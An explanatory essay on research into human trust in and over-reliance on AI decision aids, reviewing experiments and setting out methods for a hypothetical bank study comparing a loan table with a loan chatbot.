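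In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting a decision aid's advice. The 199 participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Two ordinary versions of the aid showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the other three, one made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one made them click a button to see it, and one made them decide alone first.

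When the aid had misread the picture, people followed it in 64 per cent of cases with the ordinary versions and 48 per cent with the versions that prompted thought. The prompts reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. On the same questions, people found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time with no aid, 27 per cent with the prompts and 8 per cent with an ordinary version.

The prompts did not improve accuracy across all questions. Judging by the published averages, they lowered acceptance of right suggestions from about 72 to 67 per cent, which roughly cancelled the benefit of accepting fewer wrong ones. In signal detection terms, people became less ready to accept advice and somewhat better at judging it, with d′ rising from about 0.2 to 0.5.

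Participants rated the versions with prompts as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them lower for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and for wanting to use the system frequently (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. The evidence that people disliked what helped them is therefore weaker than the abstract's claim of a clear trade-off suggests. Some of that evidence comes from correlations across participants. Those who trusted the aid more were more likely to follow it when it suggested the wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it suggested the right one.

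### What newer experiments add

Results from Spillner and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on one of these prompts, which requires people to decide alone before seeing the AI's advice. Participants who decided first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice, compared with those who saw the advice immediately. Trust ratings showed no overall effect. Among participants who received explanations, though, those who decided first gave higher trust ratings (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09), so in this group the ratings moved in the same direction as over-reliance.

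Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict with the 2021 experiment. Someone who has already studied a picture of a meal can see that the aid has missed the potatoes, but someone who has studied a student's grades and family background has no such way to tell that a dropout prediction is wrong, and may take the AI's disagreement as a reason to doubt herself. The 2021 experiment also combined deciding first with two other prompts and found no significant differences among the three, so it is not strong evidence for any one of them.

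Researchers can calculate a switch rate or a weight of advice only if they ask participants for a decision before showing them the advice, and asking first may change how participants use it. A study that measures switching may therefore not predict how people use advice from a product that shows its recommendation immediately.

Other recent work supports the warning about ratings. He and colleagues (2025) found that a language-model chat increased over-reliance without raising trust ratings. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared a group whose automation became more reliable during the experiment with a group whose automation became less reliable. People's use of the advice rose in one group and fell in the other, but trust ratings did not change in either. The researchers suspect that making people respond before they saw the advice may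 have affected how they regarded the advice.

Research also has not settled how to improve appropriate reliance. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis found that changing the aid or the task had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Almost all the participants were novices, so even the positive results may not apply to experienced loan officers.

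### How closely trust and reliance are related

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with their use of it. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low" and conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Patton (2023) reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the review, in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton uses "dependence" for what other researchers call reliance, and keeps "reliance" for cases where a person accepts an alarm system's signal that all is well.

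The correlation of 0.25 between trust and agreement in the student experiment fits this description. However, such correlations are low partly because a short experiment measures behaviour badly. Each participant made fifteen decisions, and agreement rates had a standard deviation of 0.125. If all participants had been equally ready to accept advice, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.11. This calculation overstates the role of chance because some cases were easier than others, but real differences between people probably account for well under half of the variation.

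If a third of the variation in agreement was real and the trust questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.90, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.25 / √(0.90 × 0.33) = 0.46. Trust and reliance would still be distinct, but considerably more strongly related than the raw correlation suggests.

Pooling different designs can distort the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI, just as it can distort the correlation between trust and usability. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement across all participants, but correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within its three explanation conditions. These figures can all be correct only if the conditions differed enormously in both trust and agreement, so some of the minus signs may be errors.

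Self-confidence also weakens the link between trust and behaviour. A loan officer can trust the aid and still overrule it because she trusts herself more. In the face-matching experiment, trust alone correlated at only 0.18 with improvement, measured as a share of the improvement possible. When Carragher and colleagues subtracted people's confidence in their own ability from their trust, the correlation rose to 0.32. Patton also found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

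Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Pharmer and colleagues point out that as a task gets harder, people may depend more on an aid because they are struggling, but trust it less because it makes more mistakes. A loan officer with a complicated file might follow advice she would otherwise question, because she has no better idea herself.

Reliance can also affect the trust rating. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust after each of 40 decisions in a picture-memory task. Wrong advice lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong. Two officers who receive the same bad recommendation may therefore report different levels of trust afterwards if only one followed it. Researchers studying how trust affects reliance can compare each decision with the trust reported just before it, as *Adjust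 for Trust* (2025) does.

### Behaviour is not a pure measure of trust

An interface can change people's decisions without changing how much they trust the aid, because it can make the advice easier or harder to check. A borrower who can see the interest rate and total cost beside a recommendation can check it in seconds. If she has to ask for each figure in a chat, she may accept the recommendation to avoid the effort. Researchers who doubt trust ratings therefore cannot simply measure decisions instead.

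Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A simple version of this idea shows how trust and usability both enter the decision. Let *q* be the chance, in the user's opinion, that the advice is wrong, *L* what she would lose by following wrong advice, and *k* the cost of checking in time and effort. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worth the effort when:

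*q* × *L* > *k*

More trust lowers *q*, while a better interface may lower *k*. Either can change how often she checks and therefore how much wrong advice she accepts.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to keep trust constant by not naming the AI, calling its answers "suggestions" and not telling participants how accurate it was.

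In one study, some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. The path went through a wall when the AI was wrong. This explanation reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones. In another study, some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but were tedious to follow. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium and large mazes than people who saw the highlighted path.

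The researchers also made the AI's mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted wrong advice, so over-reliance can disappear when checking takes almost no effort. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people just defer to computers.

As the inequality predicts, participants accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. For someone who believed the AI was wrong one time in five, checking was worth an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The AI and its interface were the same at both rates, so the change in behaviour is unlikely to reflect a change in trust.

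Mazes are an artificial test because the whole answer is on the screen and anyone can verify it, whereas a loan officer can't check whether an applicant will lose his job. The experiments also measured what happened when effort and rewards changed, but not whether trust ratings stayed the same. Even so, they make it unsafe to treat acceptance of advice as a measure of trust.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the results of their pilot studies changed with small interface details, such as a progress bar, the total number of questions, a name for the AI, feedback on answers and a statement of the AI's accuracy. Some of these could change trust, but a progress bar more plausibly changes how much effort people are willing to make.

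Signal detection analysis does not solve this problem. Suppose an officer accepts every recommendation she doesn't check and finds every mistake when she does. If she checks half the recommendations, she accepts all the right advice and half the wrong advice. If an awkward screen makes her check only a fifth, she accepts 80 per cent of the wrong advice. Her sensitivity (d′) falls and her criterion (c) becomes more negative, so she seems worse at judging advice and more willing to accept it, although neither her skill nor her trust has changed.

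### Reading ratings and behaviour together

Decisions show whether an interface leads people to use advice well, which ratings cannot establish. Ratings help to explain those decisions, and they show what people think of an aid that they had little choice but to use. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to the loan table or the loan chat, and both versions give the same advice. The combination of results then narrows down the explanations:

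| Trust rating for the chat | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | No change | No change | A more pleasant experience, or trust that these decisions did not depend on |
| Higher | More | More | Greater trust, less checking, or both |
| No change | More | More | Checking became harder or accepting became easier |
| No change or lower | More | Less | People can judge the advice better |

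A finding of "no change" is meaningful only if the study was large enough to detect a change that matters. If each person makes fifteen decisions, four of them on wrong advice, a study could easily miss a moderate increase in over-reliance.

The most ambiguous result is that people trust the chat more and accept more of both kinds of advice. They may check less because they trust it, or because it hides the figures, and they may like it more for unrelated reasons. A record of how often they open the underlying figures would show that checking fell, but not why. Making the same figures equally easy to find in both versions would help, because effort could then not explain any remaining difference in checking.

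## How to compare different designs in one study

Suppose the bank commissions a full study of the loan table and the loan chat. The researcher first has to decide whether to estimate the effect of the whole design or the effect of conversation apart from ease of use, because this affects how she builds both versions. To test the whole design, she should have the designers make each version as convenient as they can. To test conversation alone, she has to make the versions equally easy to use or vary ease of use separately.

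She should preregister this choice, which means publishing the question and the planned analysis before collecting data. A prediction that "trust will be higher with the chat" is too vague because it fits both questions. The plan should name the effect, the trust score (with or without items about ease of use) and the rules for excluding participants.

An exclusion rule can bias a comparison even in a preregistered study. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, asked people to rate the credibility of health claims presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. They preregistered the study but excluded 49 people who could not say afterwards which format they had seen, leaving a final sample of 405. Like dropping people who fail an attention check after the session,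 this rule could have made the groups differ in more than the format they saw.

### Keeping the advice the same

Each participant in the bank's study helps 20 fictional borrowers choose between two loans. Which loan will cost less depends partly on later events, such as a rise in interest rates. For each borrower, the aid recommends a loan, the participant accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the screen then shows which loan cost less.

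The researcher prepares all the recommendations in advance, and the chat and table versions retrieve them from the same file. Both show the interest rate, monthly payment and total cost in the same order. The chat puts these figures into sentences the researcher wrote beforehand, because a language model composing its own replies might give reasons that table users never see. The result may therefore not apply to chatbots that compose their own replies.

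*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received identical information as a static encyclopedia page, as a video of a chatbot typing its answer, or in a synthetic voice. The second experiment also removed the brand names for some participants, which made no detectable difference. But participants only watched, read or listened, so the experiments cannot show what happens when people ask their own questions.

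Response times should also match across designs, unless speed is part of what the bank wants to test. If the chat takes four seconds to reply, the table should take four seconds to appear.

The order of the cases can also affect trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people who knew the subject started with high trust if the system's early answers were correct, and their trust fell as it made more mistakes. Those who saw mistakes early started with low trust, which recovered only slightly. If the loan chat made its mistakes late and the table made them early, the chat might seem more trustworthy for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore prepare several sequences of cases and give each to equal numbers of table and chat users.

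Any accuracy figure in the instructions should match the aid's accuracy on the cases participants will see. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers told participants how accurate a model was on other data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy differed. If the bank tells people that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, 18 of its 20 recommendations should be right.

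### Removing avoidable faults

A small pilot study can reveal faults unrelated to the difference between dashboards and chatbots. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, 20 people used both a commercial factory dashboard and a chatbot that the researchers built. One participant zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back. Others had to reopen and re-sort views repeatedly to compare machines. A clearer back button would probably have solved the first problem, so that problem should not count against dashboards in general. The second may be harder to avoid when a dashboard spreads its data over many views.

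The bank's researcher could watch ten people use each version, note where they get stuck, fix those problems and repeat the test with new people. Both versions should go through the same number of rounds, because otherwise she may end up comparing a chat that has been improved through testing with a table that hasn't.

Pilot participants should look up figures, such as a loan's total cost, without seeing any recommendations. Otherwise, the quality of the advice could affect their usability ratings, as it did in the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. Completion times and errors are a further check on these ratings, since a person can rate a version as easy to use while misreading its figures.

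### Testing whether two versions are equally easy

Suppose 30 people use each version in the pilot, and the chat scores 4 points higher on the 100-point System Usability Scale. With a standard deviation of 16, this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.34), but that does not show that the versions are equally usable. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 11, so the chat could be 10 points better.

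Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and nearly all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result. He recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

The researcher first chooses a margin, say 5 points. She then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the chat's advantage is greater than −5 and whether it is less than +5. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, she can treat the versions as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

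Lakens gives an approximate formula for the sample size, assuming that the true difference is zero. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence, the number of people in each group is:

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (margin / standard deviation)² = 2 × 2.927² / (5/16)² ≈ 176

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and the 1.282 from the 80 per cent power. A standard deviation of 16 is close to the spread in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. If the chat is really 2 points easier, the chance of demonstrating equivalence with 176 people per group falls to about 54 per cent, so it helps to make the versions as similar as possible before the test.

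With 176 people per group and an observed difference of 1.5 points, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 4.3, and the versions would pass. They would also pass with 1,000 people per group and a difference of 1.8 points. That difference would be statistically significant, but the chat would be easier to use by less than the margin.

The acceptable margin depends on the size of the trust difference the researcher hopes to interpret. A margin of 5 usability points is not strict, since the two displays in the vehicle experiment differed by 4.5. If the chat scores 0.6 points higher on a seven-point trust scale, a 5-point usability difference could explain the whole increase only if each usability point added 0.12 points of trust. At that rate, the full range of the usability scale would add 12 points of trust, more than the trust scale allows. If the trust difference were only 0.1 points,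 the same usability difference could plausibly explain it. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would give better protection against this but require about 702 people per group.

### When matching removes the feature

Some differences in ease of use are part of what a feature does. In the factory study, one participant called the chatbot "one shot" because you ask a question and get the answer without hunting for it. To make answers equally easy to get from the loan chat and the table, the researcher would have to slow the chat down, which would mean testing a chat that nobody would build, or give the table a box that answers questions, which would mean comparing two chats.

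A fault is avoidable if designers could remove it and people would still recognise the version as a table or a chat. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero applied a looser standard. They included a photograph and sharing buttons in their article, and a username that suggested medical expertise in their forum. They argue that such features belong to the formats and that removing them would undermine the comparison. This argument is convincing for the forum's threads of replies, but less so for the username, because a hint of medical expertise could raise credibility in any format.

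Instead of matching the versions, the researcher can build an easy and an awkward version of each. In the easy versions, all the figures appear together. In the awkward ones, table users open three tabs and chat users ask three questions to see the same figures. She assigns each participant to one of the four versions at random. The average trust ratings might be:

| | Figures together | Figures in three steps |
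|---|---|---|
| Table | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Chat | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Here ease of use adds 0.4 points in both interfaces, and conversation adds 0.1 points at both levels of ease. If the researcher had compared only the awkward table with the easy chat, she would have found a difference of 0.5 points and might have credited it to conversation. Because she controls ease of use, she does not need to adjust for usability ratings. The conclusion still depends on opening tabs and asking questions taking similar amounts of work, which she can check by timing people in the pilot.

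### Trust at two levels of reliability

If the aid is equally reliable for everyone, the researcher can find out which version people trust more, but not whether their trust depends on how reliable the aid is. She can test both by crossing interface with reliability. Half the table users and half the chat users get an aid that is right for 13 of the 20 borrowers (65 per cent), and the rest get one that is right for 18 (90 per cent).

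Here are the average trust ratings that the two versions might receive, along with those of a third, flattering chat:

| Version | Trust at 65% reliability | Trust at 90% reliability | Average level | Sensitivity to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Chat | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Flattering chat | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary chat raises trust by 0.6 points at both levels of reliability. Its users and table users both rate the more reliable aid 0.8 points higher, so the two groups respond equally to the aid's quality. The flattering chat also raises trust, but its users hardly distinguish a good aid from a poor one. A study that tested only 90 per cent reliability would have found almost no difference between the two chats.

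The health experiment produced a similar pattern with true and false claims. Average credibility did not differ significantly between the article and the chat, so comparing only the overall averages would have missed a change in the gap between true and false claims. On a five-point scale, people rated true claims 0.99 points higher than false ones in articles, but only 0.53 points higher in chats. Most of the change came from false claims, which seemed more credible in the chat.

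That experiment used only two true and two false claims, so the size of the effect may depend on the topics. Anderl and colleagues guarded against this better by writing an accurate and an inaccurate version of each topic and varying which topics contained the errors. In their second experiment, people were significantly worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information with the typed chat than with the static page, but the difference was not significant in their first. Both studies measured how well people distinguished individual pieces of information, which is related to, but not the same as, noticing how often an aid is right.

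Detecting a difference in sensitivity takes many more people than detecting a difference in level. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a researcher needs about 88 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in average trust. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in sensitivity, she needs about 349 in each group, or nearly 1,400 in all. To claim that the table and the chat have the same sensitivity, she also needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result doesn't show that they are the same.

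Letting each participant try both a reliable and an unreliable aid may cost less, but a bad experience with one could affect how they judge the other. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes an experiment with this design, in which half the participants used the more trustworthy agent first. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The effect could be stronger in the loan study, where both aids come from the same bank.

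### One version each or both

The researcher also has to decide whether each participant uses one version (a between-subjects design) or both (a within-subjects design). People differ a lot in how much they trust any automation. If each person rates both versions, subtracting one rating from the other removes much of this variation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.50, 100 people who use both versions give as precise an estimate as 400 people who use one each, so the equivalence test for usability would need 88 people instead of 352.

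Having each person rate both versions can make the estimated effect much more precise. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment in which people rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The estimated effect of the wording had a standard error of 0.033 using both ratings, compared with 0.070 using only each person's first rating.

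But the first version can influence ratings of the second. People may get better at the task or grow tired, so the researcher should counterbalance the order, with half the participants starting with the table and half with the chat. Counterbalancing removes influences that are the same in both orders. Ho and Min emphasise in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) that it does not remove carry-over effects that depend on which version came first.

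A contrast effect is an example. After the chat, the table may seem worse than it would have seemed alone, and after the table, the chat may seem better. Suppose people would give the table 3.4 and the chat 4.0 if they saw nothing else:

| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Table, then chat | Table: 3.4 | Chat: 4.0 + 0.1 = 4.1 |
| Chat, then table | Chat: 4.0 | Table: 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1 |

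The chat's advantage is 0.6 in the first session and 1.0 in the second. The average, 0.8, is too high by 0.2. In Liu and Zhang's terms, the carry-over gap is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4, and the average is wrong by half the gap. If both second ratings had fallen by 0.3, perhaps because people were bored, the gap would have been zero and the average correct.

Carry-over can also shrink a difference, for example if people try to answer consistently or let their opinion of the first version affect their opinion of the second. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (2021), Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended repeated measurement in survey experiments because it increased precision with little sign of bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* then tested the claim on six classic political science experiments with 13,163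 people, and found that repeated measurement consistently made effects smaller, though not by much on average.

There is less evidence about interfaces, and it does not settle which influence is stronger. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people reacted more negatively to missing information about a restaurant in a conversation than in a table, but the difference was smaller when they saw both formats. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) suggests that studies where people see only one version may instead miss a difference. Participants who each saw one of two kinds of decision support gave them similar ratings, perhaps because they had nothing to compare theirs with.

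That concern has some merit. *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* (Lambdin and Shaffer, 2009) recounts an experiment in which one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221. On average, 9 got the higher rating, presumably because people compared it with other single-digit numbers. Similarly, borrowers might judge the loan chat against the best chatbot they have used and the loan table against an old spreadsheet. The chat could then get a lower rating even if people who used both would trust the chat more. One remedy is to have everyone use and rate the same simple aid before the main task, which gives both groups a common standard.

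Researchers often test for carry-over and combine the sessions if the result is not significant. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test of the main effect. In the spending experiment, they artificially lowered the second rating by 0.20 points on a three-point scale in one of the two orders, and the test still did not detect a carry-over gap. They advise researchers to explain in advance why the gap should be small, and to report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. For example, if the average advantage of the chat were 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.1, the gap would have to reach 1.0 before the interval included zero.

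They also recommend a regression that includes the version, the session and their interaction, with standard errors that allow for correlation between each person's ratings. The version's coefficient is the effect in the first session, and adding half the interaction coefficient gives the average effect over both sessions. Unlike a simple paired comparison, this works even when more people start with one version than with the other.

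Ho and Min suggest a break between sessions to let carry-over fade. A week's break might relieve boredom, but people will still remember that an easier version exists. They also suggest randomising again before the second session, so that some people use the same version twice. Even so, they do not recommend a within-subjects design for estimating an average effect unless practical constraints require it.

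For the bank, a good compromise is to have each participant use one version for all 20 borrowers and rate their trust before seeing the other version. The first session is a clean between-subjects experiment and provides the main result. The second shows which version people prefer after seeing both, which is useful if customers will be able to switch between them.

### What participants guess and when to ask

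People who use both versions and rate their trust twice can probably tell that the researcher is comparing the versions, so they may give the ratings they think she wants. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), such influences often go uncontrolled in studies involving computers, even when researchers measure performance.

Participants who see both conditions cannot always guess the hypothesis. Lambdin and Shaffer showed 72 psychology students both versions of three well-known experiments on decision-making and asked them what the researchers expected to find. Under a lenient marking scheme, 7, 32 and 3 per cent guessed correctly. However, those hypotheses concerned subtle effects of wording, and it is much easier to guess that a bank hopes its new chatbot will do better than a table.

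Participants can also guess the hypothesis without going along with it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results of survey experiments with more than 12,000 people. The bank's researcher can still reduce the risk by describing both versions as equally new and not mentioning who built them. She can ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, but she should not drop those who guessed correctly, because the version they used may have affected their guess.

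The researcher measures participants' general tendency to trust automation before the session. The main trust questionnaire should come straight after the last decision and before any questions about usability or engagement. The length of the survey is probably a smaller concern. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports five surveys with 15,159 people in which moving items earlier or later made little difference. A closely related question immediately before an item could still influence the answer.

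Researchers can track how trust changes by asking about it during the task, as Yang and colleagues did in their picture-memory experiment. But frequent questions may make participants watch the aid more critically. One question after every five borrowers is a reasonable compromise.

Researchers need to collect a rating in each condition if they want it to help explain a difference between conditions. Anderl and colleagues asked about credibility after each topic but about enjoyment only once, at the end. They can therefore test whether people who enjoyed the session more found the information more credible overall, but not whether enjoyment made the inaccurate topics in particular more convincing.

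### More than one table and one chat

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of one table with one chat shows only how those two interfaces differ. Another team's chat might have a different tone, and another table might be better organised. To learn about chats and tables in general, the researcher needs several of each, preferably from different designers who work to the same brief and use the same 20 recommendations.

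She can then analyse the ratings with a mixed model, which separates the average effect of conversation from the peculiarities of each interface:

trust rating = average for tables + effect of chat + deviation of this interface + deviation of this participant

Suppose interfaces of the same type differ in the average trust they earn, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and participants' ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 people using tables and 200 using chats, the standard error of the chat's effect is:

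√(2 × 0.3² / number of interfaces of each type + 2 × 1² / 200)

| Interfaces of each type | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.16 |

With only one interface of each type, the standard error would not fall below 0.42 even with a million participants. An ordinary analysis would ignore the variation among interfaces of the same type and give a standard error of 0.10. That is correct for comparing these two interfaces but much too small for a claim about conversational interfaces in general.

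The results may also depend on the cases. If every participant sees the same 20 borrowers, the chat might do well only because those borrowers' problems are easy to explain in sentences. Anderl and colleagues reran their analysis with a model that let average credibility differ between participants and between topics, and got consistent results. A stricter model would also let the chat's effect differ between topics or, in the loan study, between borrowers, to show whether the chat raises trust for most borrowers or only for a few.

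### Matching the design to the question

No single study answers every question well, so the bank may have to choose among these designs. The claims in the last column assume random assignment and enough participants.

| Research question | Design | Analysis | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which finished product will customers trust more? | Each person uses one version, as the bank would launch it | Difference in average trust, without adjusting for usability | This chat, as a whole, raises or lowers trust compared with this table |
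| Does conversation affect trust when ease of use is nearly equal? | Repair avoidable faults, then match the versions | Equivalence test for usability, then difference in trust | A usability difference larger than the margin does not explain the result |
| How much do conversation and ease of use each contribute? | Easy and awkward versions of both interfaces | Effect of each factor and their interaction | Conversation changes trust by this much at the levels of ease tested |
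| Does trust respond to how good the aid is? | Both interfaces at two levels of reliability | Difference between the interfaces in sensitivity, with a confidence interval | Users of one version distinguish good aids from poor ones better, worse or about equally well |
| Do people use the advice better? | The same crossed design, with a record of every decision | Acceptance of right and wrong advice, counted separately | One version leads to more appropriate reliance on this task |
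| Which version do people prefer after trying both? | Each person uses both, in random order | Preferences, reported separately for each order | People who can compare the versions prefer this one |
| Do chats in general earn more trust than tables? | Several chats and several tables | Mixed model that allows for differences between interfaces and between cases | Chats like these earn more or less trust, on average, than tables like these |
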